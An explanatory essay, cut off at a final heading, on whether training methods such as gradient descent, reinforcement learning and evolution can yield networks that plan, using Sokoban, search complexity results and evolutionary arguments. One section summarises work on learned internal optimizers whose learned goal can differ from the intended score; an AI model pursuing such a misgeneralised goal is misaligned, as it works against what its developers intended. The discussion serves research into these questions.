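# Can general learning methods, given enough computing power, produce systems that plan?

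## What planning is, and what it would mean for training to produce it

Planning is choosing an action by predicting the outcomes of several possible actions and comparing those outcomes with a goal. A chess player plans when she thinks through the likely replies to a move before making it. Programmers have written planning procedures for computers since the 1950s, but most current AI systems are trained instead. Engineers set up a neural network, a large set of simple calculations governed by adjustable numbers called weights, and choose how to score its performance. A training process then adjusts the weights until the network scores well. Nobody writes a planning procedure into such a network. Mathematics, biology and the record of AI research all have some bearing on whether one can form there anyway, given enough computing power. The answer also depends a good deal on what counts as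 planning.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, compare definitions of planning from different fields. In classical AI, planning is a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal state. Neuroscientists describe it as selecting actions by how desirable their outcomes are. Researchers in reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by trial and error to favour actions that earned more reward, usually also require the system to consult an explicit world model, an internal representation from which it can predict the results of actions. Bush and colleagues drop that requirement and say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, by whatever method, and acts differently because of them.

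Look-ahead is the part of planning in which a system works out future states or moves before it acts. The word applies whether a programmer wrote the procedure or training produced it.

### Habits, heuristics and the word "model-free"

A learner driver plans each manoeuvre, but after some practice she changes gear without thinking. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to illustrate the shift from goal-directed action to habit. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013), a review of the field, describes a test psychologists use to tell the two apart. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, makes the food unpalatable, and then lets the rat press again without giving it any food, so that it learns nothing new during the test. A rat that presses less is acting on what the lever leads to and how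 much it wants that now. A rat that has been trained for a very long time tends to keep pressing.

The usual explanation is that the habit depends on a stored value, an estimate of how much reward lever-pressing has brought in the past, which only fresh experience can change. Goal-directed control builds a tree of possible future actions and states and adds up the value of each branch, so a change in the food's value alters the choice at once. The processing and memory this requires grow quickly with every extra step of depth, while using the stored value requires almost none. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) warns that if the experimenter fails to devalue the reward properly, goal-directed actions will look like habits in the test.

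A heuristic is a rule for going from a situation to a good action or estimate without working out consequences. The chess advice "castle early" is an example. Habits work in much the same way, and so does a lookup table that stores an action for each situation.

"Model-free" has two meanings. Dolan and Dayan use it for control by stored values, which is close to "habitual". In AI it describes what engineers supplied. A model-free agent is given no model of its surroundings and no planning procedure, while a model-based agent has a model, given or learned, and a procedure that uses it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, is given the rules of the game and a hand-written tree search, a procedure that explores branching sequences of moves. Its successor MuZero learns its own model but keeps the hand-written search. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues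 (2019) trained agents that were given neither and tested whether they planned anyway. Model-free planning would be close to a contradiction in Dolan and Dayan's sense, but the AI sense fits the question of what training can produce, because it leaves open whether a model-free agent plans.

### Two things called search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish two kinds of search. Training searches through possible settings of a network's weights for ones that score better. The trained network may also search through possible plans each time it has to act. They call the training process the base optimizer and a network that searches internally a mesa-optimizer. Training need not produce a mesa-optimizer. They compare a network without internal search to a bottle cap, which keeps water in because a person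 searched through possible designs, though the cap itself does no searching. It is an open question under what conditions training produces a network that plans.

On their account, a network that plans compares outcomes with the goal it learned in training, which may differ from the score the programmers chose. If every door in the training mazes was red, the network may have learned to head for red things rather than doors. It could then plan competently and still score badly when the doors are blue, so a poor score doesn't prove that the network isn't planning.

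The training methods differ in how they vary a candidate and in where chance comes in. Biological evolution varies organisms through mutation and the mixing of parents' genes, whether or not the changes help, and variants that leave more offspring become more common. Chance also affects which individuals survive.

Evolution strategies apply the idea to neural networks. A program makes many copies of the weights, adds a little random noise to each copy, runs every copy on the task, and moves the original weights in the direction of the noise added to the high-scoring copies. The program needs only the scores from the task.

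Gradient descent replaces the random trial with a calculation. For each weight *w* it works out how fast the error *L* would change if *w* changed, and takes a small step downhill:

*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η sets the size of the step. The starting weights and the examples used for each step are chosen at random. "Stochastic search" means improving a candidate by trying partly random variations and keeping those that score better, so the term describes evolution exactly but gradient descent only loosely.

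RL puts the chance into behaviour. At each step the network outputs a probability for every action, and the program draws one action according to those probabilities. Guez and colleagues then shift the weights in proportion to

(*g* − *v*) · ∇ log π(*a*)

where π(*a*) is the probability that the network gave to the action, *g* is the reward that followed (later rewards may count for less), and *v* is the network's own estimate of the reward to come. If the action turned out better than the estimate, the shift makes it more likely next time. If it turned out worse, less likely. There is no term for planning in this formula, nor in any of the other methods.

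### A small puzzle

Sokoban, a Japanese puzzle game of the early 1980s, is a favourite testing ground for this question. A player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, among walls and boxes. Walking into a box pushes it one square, provided that the square beyond is free of walls and other boxes. The player cannot pull. The puzzle ends when every box stands on a target. Because nobody can pull a box back, one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable, and no known method solves all large puzzles quickly. Researchers commonly use puzzles with four boxes. One box is enough to show the problem (# is wall, - is floor, P the player, B the box, T the target):

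```
Original          One wall moved

# # # # #         # # # # #
# - - # #         # - - - #
# P B - #         # P B - #
# - - T #         # # - T #
# # # # #         # # # # #
```

In the original puzzle, the nearest push is to the right. It moves the box closer to the target but makes the puzzle unsolvable, because the box then has walls above it and to its right and can't be moved again. The solution takes six moves: up, right, down (pushing the box down), left, down, right (pushing it onto the target).

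A lookup table that holds this puzzle and its six moves solves it immediately. The heuristic "make the nearest push that brings the box closer to the target" gets the box stuck. A look-ahead procedure starts with the four possible pushes, since the player can reach every side of the box, and works out where each one leads. Pushing right or up leaves the box stuck. Pushing left puts it against the left-hand wall, where it can only slide into a corner. Pushing down allows two further pushes, one of which reaches the target. The procedure examines eight positions in total before the player moves.

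If one piece of wall is moved from the top right to the bottom left, pushing down becomes the fatal mistake and pushing right becomes correct (right, up, right, down). The table has no entry for this layout, and if the program uses the most similar puzzle it has stored, the third move leaves the box stuck. The nearest-push rule succeeds by luck. The look-ahead procedure succeeds again without any change because it works from the current position of the walls.

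A system can solve both puzzles without looking ahead. The nearest-push rule solves both if it is extended with "but never into a corner, unless the target is there". The patched rule will fail on some other layouts. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a plain-language summary of the work by Bush and colleagues, describes one in which the shortest route for a box runs along a corridor and then up to the target, but the player can't get underneath the box to push it up because the box itself blocks the way. A further patch could handle that layout too. Training can add thousands of such patches, and a network with that many may be very hard to tell from a planner by watching it play.

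The reward doesn't distinguish between a table, a rule and look-ahead either. Under the usual scoring (10 points for a finished puzzle, 1 for each box pushed onto a target, minus 1 for each box pushed off one, minus 0.01 per move), the six-move solution earns 10.94 whichever method produced it. Variety in the training levels can favour look-ahead. Guez and colleagues trained on as many as 900,000 different levels, where storing an answer to each would be clumsy and wouldn't help with a new level.

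### How to tell

Researchers disagree about whether behaviour can settle whether a system plans. Guez and colleagues define planning by its effects, and see little sense in denying that a network plans if it has learned to imitate a planning procedure almost perfectly. Hubinger and colleagues hold that whether a system searches depends on its internal structure, which behaviour alone does not determine. If planning means *working out* what would follow, then the internal process is what counts and behaviour is evidence for it. That evidence can still be strong. When there are far more puzzles than a network could store, near-perfect play on new ones is hard to explain without some general procedure.

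The most common test for planning is to present unfamiliar cases, and it works best when designed to rule out a particular rival explanation. A preprint by Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026), *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, does this with animals. They built mazes from a six-by-six grid of towers joined by walkways and picked a new goal at random for every trial, which made fixed routes of little use. They used a computer to select layouts in which the shortest path often leads away from the goal, so that a mouse following the shortest path would often turn differently from one heading straight for the goal. On the two layouts selected this way, at junctions where the two strategies called for different turns, eight mice chose the shortest path well above chance on their first day. This is strong evidence that heading straight for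 the goal was not their main strategy. The mice could still have been following some other rule that nobody thought to test, and so could a network that solves new Sokoban levels.

Another test is whether a system does better when given extra time to think. A table or a fixed rule gives the same answer however long one waits. In the original puzzle, a look-ahead procedure with time to consider only one push reaches four positions, none of them solved, but with time for a second push it finds the answer. Guez and colleagues forced trained agents to stand still at the start of a level, and the agents then solved more of the harder levels. Bush and colleagues accept this as planning-like behaviour but not as proof of planning, since some other mechanism might also improve with time. A negative result is weak evidence too, because a planner that had already finished its calculation would gain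 nothing from the extra time.

The remaining test is to look for signs of future moves inside the network. If a network plans, then before the player moves in the original puzzle, its internal activity should contain something like "this box goes down, then right". Researchers look for this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from the activity. A probe might compute the answer itself, so Bush and colleagues also train probes on the bare picture of the board and check that these do much worse. Even if the information is present, the network might not use it. Researchers test this with an intervention, in which they change the activity to encode a different route for the box and check whether the player follows it.

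### Three claims

Discussions of learning and planning often run together three claims that need separate evidence.

- Possibility: training that only keeps what scores well can produce a system that plans.
- Cost: it can do so with an amount of compute (the calculation spent) that somebody could afford.
- Superiority: it does better than methods into which people build their own knowledge, the view that the RL pioneer Richard Sutton made famous in a short essay of 2019.

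One clear case is enough to show that general learning methods can produce planning, however long the training took. A claim about how much computing power this takes needs figures. A claim that general methods work better than methods with built-in knowledge needs a comparison on the same task with similar resources. It also needs agreement on what counts as built-in knowledge, which is hard to reach. For example, the network that Guez and colleagues used has no built-in planning procedure, but its memory is laid out as a grid, like a Sokoban board, and that could count as built-in knowledge of the task.

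Mathematical proofs can show whether it is possible for learning to produce planning, but they show how much computing it would take only when they include a limit on how long the search will take. Evolution is a precedent for possibility, but on a scale that nobody could repeat, and how much it implies about machines depends on how closely their training resembles it. The history of AI is mainly evidence on whether learning works better than hand-written methods, and that evidence is messy because the winning programs, such as AlphaZero, often combined learning with hand-written search. Training experiments can test all three claims, but only on tasks small enough to run many times. Studies of the inner workings of networks are the best evidence on whether a system looks ahead or follows a very good set of rules, but they examine one network at a time. Tests of language models show what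 large and expensive training achieves in practice, but these models learn from enormous amounts of human writing that is full of plans, so a correct plan may come partly from memory.

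## What mathematics says about finding a planner by search

One way to prove that a network can plan is to write down weights that make it do so. Such weights almost certainly exist, because a planning procedure is a program, and a large enough network with a memory can run any program that fits on an ordinary computer. Proving that training would find them is much harder, because training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them using only a score.

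### Trying every program

The crudest way to find a planner is to try every possible program. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a version of this that is, in one sense, the best search possible. It requires a problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as Sokoban, where a computer can replay a proposed list of moves and test whether every box ends on a target.

Levin's universal search works in rounds, and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* gives the rule for sharing out the time. In its simplest form, a program of ℓ bits may run for 2^(*i* − ℓ) steps in round *i*. Each extra bit of length halves a program's share, and each new round doubles everyone's. A solver that is ℓ bits long and needs *T* steps therefore finishes once 2^*i* reaches 2^ℓ · *T*. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, write the resulting guarantee as

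*T*_U(*x*) ≤ 2^ℓ(A) · *T*_A(*x*)

where *T*_A(*x*) is the time that the best solver A takes on puzzle *x*, and *T*_U(*x*) is the time that universal search takes without knowing A. The factor 2^ℓ(A) is the same for every puzzle, however large.

For a solver 100 bits long, about twelve characters of text, the search is slower than the solver by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A machine running 10¹⁸ steps a second would need some 40,000 years, even if the solver itself finished in a single step. For a solver of 1,000 bits, or roughly two lines of code, the factor is about 10³⁰¹, and the same machine would need more than 10²⁷⁵ years. A better search method probably can't avoid this problem. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, notes that no universal search can reduce the slowdown to a fixed power of the program's length unless P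 = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe that this is false.

The numbers look very different if the score rewards partial progress. Suppose that exactly one program is right, and compare three ways of scoring the attempts:

| The score rises when | Most trials needed, 100 bits | Most trials needed, 1,000 bits |
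|---|---|---|
| the whole program is right | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ |
| a block of ten bits is right | 10,240 | 102,400 |
| a single bit is right | 100 | 1,000 |

In the middle row, the search tries all 1,024 settings of one block, keeps the best, and moves on to the next block. So the length of a planning program is a very poor guide to how much computing is needed to find it. That depends mainly on whether the score improves during the search.

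Experience with other problems helps too. Achille and Soatto prove that the most a universal solver can gain from training data is given by

log₂(speed-up) = *I*(*h* : *D*)

where *I*(*h* : *D*) is the number of bits of information that the solution *h* shares with the data *D*. Every shared bit halves the search. If earlier problems supplied 960 of the thousand bits, about 10¹² trials would remain, which is feasible. Schmidhuber's program builds on the same idea by reusing its solutions to earlier tasks. Achille and Soatto add a warning for anyone who hopes to get insight from compute alone: a system with unlimited time can solve every checkable problem by brute force and learn nothing from it.

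### No free lunch

Critics of general learning methods often cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorems show that any two search methods that never test a candidate twice do equally well when their results are averaged over every possible way of scoring a finite set of candidates. For example, three candidates that can each score 0 or 1 can be scored in eight ways. A method that tests two candidates will find a 1 in six of the eight, whichever two it tests and however cleverly it picks the second.

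The average covers all possible assignments of scores, and in nearly all of them the scores follow no pattern, so good results so far are no guide to where to look next. The scores of neural networks do follow patterns. A network usually performs about as well after a very small change to one weight, and a method that solves one Sokoban level often solves others. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 that search methods tie only on collections of problems that stay the same when the scores are shuffled among the candidates in any way. Shuffling the scores of a network's possible weights would destroy the smoothness that gradient descent depends on, so there is no reason to expect a tie on the problems people train networks for.

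The theorems matter for the claim that general methods are superior, because a search method can beat blind trial only where its assumptions fit the problem. Even a general method like gradient descent makes assumptions, such as that a small step downhill will usually lead somewhere useful, though these are far weaker than a hand-written rule about boxes in corners.

### Learning from a score alone

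Leslie Valiant's "Evolvability" (2009) asks what selection can achieve in a reasonable number of generations. In its model, an organism has a rule *r* for responding to its surroundings, and an ideal rule *f* gives the best response to every situation *x*. Each response is +1 or −1. The organism's performance is the average of *f*(*x*) · *r*(*x*), so a perfect rule scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0. Each generation produces a limited number of mutants and estimates the performance of each from a limited number of experiences. If any mutants are clearly better than the current organism, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, one that does about as well replaces it.

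Valiant calls a class of rules evolvable if this process can get close to any ideal rule in the class using resources that grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of things the organism can sense. Rules like "respond if it is warm, wet and dark" are evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally common. Such a rule can evolve one condition at a time, because adding a right condition or removing a wrong one tends to improve performance.

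Working from an earlier version of the theory, Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that evolution in Valiant's sense can efficiently learn the same things as a restricted kind of learner. This learner can propose a rule and receive a rough measure of how well it agrees with the right answers on average, but it never sees individual examples.

Parity is the standard example of something neither can learn. In a row of switches, some belong to a secret set, and the right answer is "yes" if an odd number of the switches in that set are on. If there are three switches and the secret set is the first two, guessing that the set is only the first switch gives the right answer in four of the eight possible positions, and so does every other wrong guess. With 50 switches, there are about 10¹⁵ sets to try, and a guess that is wrong about one switch scores the same as a guess that is wrong about all of them,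 so the score doesn't show which wrong guesses are closer to the secret set.

A learner who sees individual examples doesn't have this difficulty. Each example is an equation about the secret set, and around 60 of them are usually enough to solve for all 50 switches. The difficulty of parity therefore comes from the feedback rather than the complexity of the rule.

Gradient descent meets the same obstacle when it relies on noisy averages over many examples. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed in 2020 that, in principle, a suitably constructed network trained by gradient descent on one example at a time can avoid this obstacle and learn anything that an efficient method can learn. However, the construction is very artificial and does not resemble ordinary networks.

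Neither Valiant nor Feldman deals with planning directly. Whether a planner is more like the warm-wet-dark rule or more like parity depends on whether part of a planner earns part of the reward, as it probably does in Sokoban. A network that checks where one push leads can avoid pushing boxes into some corners, and checking a second push will help it avoid more mistakes. This makes it plausible that training could build a planner step by step, but doesn't prove that it will.

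### The difficulty of planning itself

Even a perfect method of finding planners would be limited by how hard planning itself is. In classical planning, a state is a list of facts, each true or false, and every action has conditions and effects. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether any sequence of actions leads to the goal is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

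Planning is difficult partly because the number of possible states doubles with each true-or-false fact needed to describe them. Twenty facts allow about a million states, and a hundred allow about 10³⁰. The shortest plan can also be extremely long. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs one at a time without putting a larger disc on a smaller one, takes at least 1,023 moves with ten discs and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ with 64. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is also PSPACE-complete.

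If PSPACE-complete problems are as hard as computer scientists believe, no method can plan quickly on every instance. This limit applies to both hand-written programs and trained networks, so it is no reason to prefer one over the other. It is also a result about the worst cases. Bylander found restricted kinds of planning that are easy, and a planner can be very useful without solving every possible problem.

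### Does training favour planners?

If a planner and a large set of heuristics would both score well, training might find either one. Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of which one results. They measure the work of finding a good action in bits, one for each halving of the options. Training can do this work in advance by tuning heuristics, or the network can do it when it meets a particular puzzle.

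Suppose that training has *P* bits of work to spend on *N* situations, each of which needs completely different behaviour. Giving the network the ability to do *x* bits of search costs *f*(*x*) bits of training. The rest has to be spread over all the situations, so the total that goes into each is

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

An extra bit of internal search is worth having as long as it uses fewer than *N* bits of training, where *N* is the number of situations the network faces. If it uses 1,000 bits and there are ten situations, the network loses 100 bits of tuning in each to gain one bit of search, which is a net loss. Across the 900,000 Sokoban levels that Guez and colleagues used, it loses about a thousandth of a bit in each for the same gain.

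Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its weakest point is the assumption that the situations have nothing in common. Sokoban levels are similar enough that a system has to learn only once to keep boxes out of corners, and can then use that lesson on almost every level.

They also argue that training could produce a planner because it tends to prefer simple solutions, and a planner can be a compact way of storing a lot of behaviour. A procedure for solving any maze takes fewer bits than a list of every turn in one long, complicated maze, so with a strong enough preference for short programs, training on a single maze could produce something that solves them all. Memory makes this easier because a network that can store intermediate results can calculate for longer. Human data may also help, because people often plan, and a network that learns to predict them may develop machinery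 it can reuse for its own planning.

Much of the case against expecting training to produce a planner concerns time. Training a network usually takes far more compute than running it, so it is more efficient to work things out during training and store the results as heuristics than to plan at run time. A penalty for slow answers also favours stored heuristics. Some tasks don't need search. A few rules are enough to play perfect noughts and crosses, for example. And if engineers supply a tree search, as they did for AlphaZero, developing its own would improve the network less.

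Training must also be able to reach the planner, a condition Hubinger and colleagues call reachability. Gradient descent makes small changes, so it needs a path along which the score keeps improving, or nearly so. A planner has to generate options, predict their results and compare them. If none of these parts is much use without the others, the planner resembles a very large block in the table above, which adds nothing to the score until it is complete.

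No theorem settles how these considerations balance, and in 2019 Hubinger and colleagues deliberately gave no concrete examples. Bush and colleagues have since found evidence of planning inside a network trained to play Sokoban, so it seems that training can produce a planner in at least one case.

### A world model is not yet a plan

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a firmer result about agents that can reach many different goals. It assumes an environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules, in which the agent sees everything, has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must be competent, meaning that its chance of reaching each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

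Let *P* be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues prove that one can work out *P* from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Roughly, the agent must repeat an action *n* times and get a certain result either at most *k* times or more than *k* times, and it can choose which to aim for. A competent agent chooses the more likely option. By varying *k* and noting where the agent's choice switches, an observer can estimate how likely the result is.

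For an outcome with a probability of one half and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 if the agent can handle 51 sub-goals. Reducing that bound to 0.0105 takes 5,001 sub-goals. For an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand, the bound at 51 sub-goals is nearly seven times the probability itself, so even a competent agent may know very little about such a rare event. Richens and colleagues separately prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not have a world model.

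They also tested the method on agents in a random artificial world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumption of competence, yet the method still recovered the world's rules with a low average error. Sokoban violates a different assumption, because the player cannot undo a move that leaves a box stuck. A further restriction is that the agent must see everything, which *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) later tried to remove.

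Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't show that a general agent must plan, because it establishes that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses one. An observer could extract the probabilities just as well from a gigantic table that lists the best action for every state and every goal, but using the table involves no prediction. Something had to calculate the table's entries, possibly the training process. The theorem also assumes a competent agent, so it leaves open whether training can produce one.

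### Proofs about reinforcement learning

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, study training itself. They define thinking as taking actions that earn no reward and don't change the outside world, but lead the agent to act better afterwards. In their model, the agent has a "thought state" alongside the state of the world, and at each step it either acts on the world or changes its thought state.

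The first result is that the best possible agent never thinks. Thinking takes time, and reward counts for less the later it arrives, so an agent that thinks and then takes an action would do better to take that action immediately.

Thinking can still be useful during training. Hanna and Corrado prove that an improvement step will replace an action with a thought only if

*v*(*s*, τ′) > *v*(*s*, τ)

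where *v* is the reward that the agent can expect, *s* is the state of the world, and τ and τ′ are the thought states before and after. In other words, the agent must already contain a better way of behaving, which the thought switches on. Their illustration is a corridor of ten positions with a reward at the right-hand end. The agent starts out walking left in one thought state and right in the other. After one round of improvement it has learned to switch to the second thought state and then walk. After four rounds it no longer bothers to switch when it is close to the reward, and after ten it has stopped thinking altogether.

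That last stage depends on the agent having room to store the right action for every state. An agent that faces more states than it can store actions for might have to keep thinking, but Hanna and Corrado leave this question open.

Language models seem to meet the condition for thinking to emerge, because they learn many ways of behaving from text before any RL begins. Hanna and Corrado asked eleven of them to add five four-digit numbers. When the models had to answer directly, none got more than 7.2% right. When the prompt included the correct running totals, leaving only the final addition, accuracy ranged from 28.5% to 96.1%. The test shows that the right intermediate text greatly improves accuracy, but not that RL would lead a model to write it.

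They did test the learning in a small grid world. An agent first learned to go to one corner after the signal A and to the opposite corner after the signal B. They then used RL to reward it for visiting both corners in order. Agents that could produce the signals themselves learned the task much faster than agents that could not, while agents without the earlier training learned nothing. One trained agent produced A, went to the first corner, produced B and went to the second. This counts as thinking under their definition, but the agent chooses between skills and need not predict where either leads.

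*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to planning. It studies a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in a branching maze that the transformer can't see in advance. Every fork has *k* branches, and the goal is at the end of one path. At each step the transformer goes down a branch or back up. It gets a reward only for reaching the goal, and an illegal move, such as trying the same branch twice, ends the attempt.

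The first result is that there are weights that make the transformer carry out depth-first search, in which an agent follows a path to its end, then backs up to the nearest fork with an untried branch. The proof gives these weights explicitly. They use two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pick out relevant pieces of its earlier input. One head keeps track of the branches already tried, and the other detects dead ends and sends the agent back up.

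Yang and colleagues then prove that training can reach such a planner. Starting with all weights at zero, RL on mazes with a single fork teaches the agent to leave a dead end and try another branch. But the agent doesn't reliably back out of a fork once it has tried every branch, so in deeper mazes, with *l* levels and *k* branches at each fork, its success rate falls roughly as 1/*k*^(*l* − 1). Further training on two-level mazes fixes this. The agent then succeeds almost every time on deeper mazes it has never encountered, up to a chosen maximum depth *L*. The bound on the length of this second stage of training grows as *k*^*L*, so with three branches at each fork, each extra level triples the bound. In simulations with three branches and up to four levels, Yang and colleagues trained for 1,000 rounds on one-level mazes and 49,600 on two-level mazes, and the results broadly agreed with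 the theory.

The proof shows that training can reach a real search procedure. Such results are rare, but this one assumes conditions that training seldom offers. Yang and colleagues fixed most of the transformer's internal connections at zero. They chose the order of the lessons and, in the proof, froze most of the trainable weights before the second stage. The agent also gets clear labels for forks, dead ends and the goal, whereas a Sokoban player has to work out that a box is stuck. In experiments with less favourable conditions, transformers have often failed to learn search on larger problems.

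This kind of search also differs from look-ahead. The agent finds out that a path is a dead end by walking down it, which does no harm because it can always walk back. A Sokoban player who explored this way would soon get a box stuck. To plan, the agent would have to run the same search on predicted positions before making a move.

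## Evolution as proof that blind search can produce planners

The proofs about training stop short of look-ahead, but evolution has produced at least one species that certainly uses it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, trace the argument from this fact to machines back to the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1976 he drew a comparison with flight: birds, bats and insects showed that heavy objects could fly long before people built aircraft. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a compact form in 2010. Applied to planning, it goes like this:

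1. Evolution is a search without foresight.
2. Evolution has produced animals that plan.
3. So a search without foresight can produce planners.
4. If a blind search can produce planners, engineers probably can too.
5. So engineers will probably build machines that plan before long.

Evolution produced humans, which shows that a blind search can produce a planner. To conclude that engineers can produce one too, we must also assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck and that a problem evolution could solve isn't too hard for people. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evidence of human ingenuity must come from outside evolution. In a talk, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Carl Shulman offers the examples of fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which people have mastered and which are hard for evolution. He therefore treats evolution's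 record as an upper limit on how hard a problem should be for us.

Engineers could also copy evolution's method by running a similar search on computers fast enough to match natural selection. This is the version of the argument that concerns general learning methods, and it depends on how much computing power the search would take. We can't learn from evolution whether general methods do better than built-in knowledge, because there was no designer's work to compare it with.

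### What every observer would see

Shulman and Bostrom's main objection is that the evolution of human-level intelligence on Earth may have been luck. Such intelligence could evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, every civilisation that looks into its own past will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, so the fact that humans evolved can't show how likely this was. If it was as unlikely as one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, engineers who reran evolution on one simulated Earth would almost certainly not get human-level intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, still treats this as the core difficulty for arguments from evolution.

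Other traits don't have this problem. Suppose echolocation evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers, and the two hypotheses are equally likely at the outset. Finding bats on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first, because observers could easily have found themselves on a planet without echolocation.

Whether intelligence deserves different treatment depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with an example in which God tosses a coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. If someone finds that she is in one of the first ten rooms, how should she think the coin landed?

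Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), she reasons as if she were a random draw from all the people who exist. Everybody is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% are after tails, so being in one of those rooms makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), she also treats her existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people, which exactly cancels the first effect and makes the odds even.

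The self-indication assumption (SIA) makes the evolutionary argument almost safe. A universe where intelligence evolves easily contains vastly more observers like us, so someone who started with even odds would conclude that easy evolution is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as hard evolution. Humans arrived late in Earth's history and we see no aliens, which limits how easy it can have been. But hardly any biological evidence could overturn a factor that large, and this makes many people suspicious of SIA. SIA also implies that anyone who assigns a nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many people like us should be certain that we live in one.

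SSA gives no such boost. If we are a random draw from all evolved civilisations, every one of them has intelligent ancestors, so our having them is no evidence. Someone who prefers SSA has to look for features of the record that observers were not bound to find.

### Evidence from timing

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the Sun will make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion years. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter argued that this timing is evidence against intelligence evolving easily. There is no obvious reason why the typical time for intelligence to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a habitable planet. If it were much shorter, humans would probably have appeared much earlier. The remaining possibility is that it is much longer, and that most planets like Earth never develop intelligence.

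The same dates also limit how many improbable steps there can have been. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. Three of the locks usually take one, ten and a hundred hours. In the successful attempts, all three open in roughly the same time, because anyone who spent longer on one of them ran out of time. Even a lock that usually takes a million years would seem to take 0.2 or 0.3 hours, so we can learn almost nothing from the times about how hard each lock is. We can learn something about how many hard locks there were, because if there were many, the last would usually open just before the hour ended.

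In evolution, a "hard step" is one that would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* such steps, in order, within a time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ. Humans arrived about four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period. Among planets where intelligence evolves at all, the share on which it arrives that early is therefore about

0.8ⁿ

With one hard step, this probability is 80%. With seven it is 21%, as Hanson calculated, with 20 it is about 1%, and with 100 it is about two in ten billion. A long series of lucky accidents is therefore very unlikely, but a single extremely lucky one remains possible, since the method can't distinguish a step that usually takes ten billion years from one that usually takes 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

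The importance of a lucky step depends on when it occurred. If it was the origin of life, engineers can ignore it, because they already have computers and don't need living cells. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one such step probably occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

### Evidence from convergence

An observer's own ancestors must have evolved everything that intelligence requires, but other branches of the tree of life did not have to. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) concludes that we can argue an evolutionary step was probable only if it occurred outside our own lineage, and suggests looking at octopuses.

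The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal with an extremely primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and ravens, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also use tools. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Shulman and Bostrom infer that getting from simple nervous systems to brains like these can't have been fantastically improbable, because it happened several times.

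They admit several gaps in this reasoning. All these animals inherited neurons, which evolved only once and might have taken enormous luck. Their common ancestor may also have had some less visible feature that made large brains possible later. For example, the eyes of humans, octopuses and flies all use proteins called opsins, which their common ancestor already had, so these eyes evolved less independently than it appears. And a crow's brain may work in a way that could never be extended to human-level intelligence. No other living species has reached that level, although this is weak evidence, since humans have driven their nearest rivals to extinction.

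Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument". SIA supports it strongly, while SSA gives mixed, perhaps moderate, support. That seems fair for human-level intelligence, but the case from convergence could be stronger for planning, because planning may have evolved more than once. *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* lists jays among the birds that researchers have shown to plan for the future. This strengthens the case only if the birds really plan, since luck on the human line alone then can't explain how planning arose.

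### What it would cost to repeat

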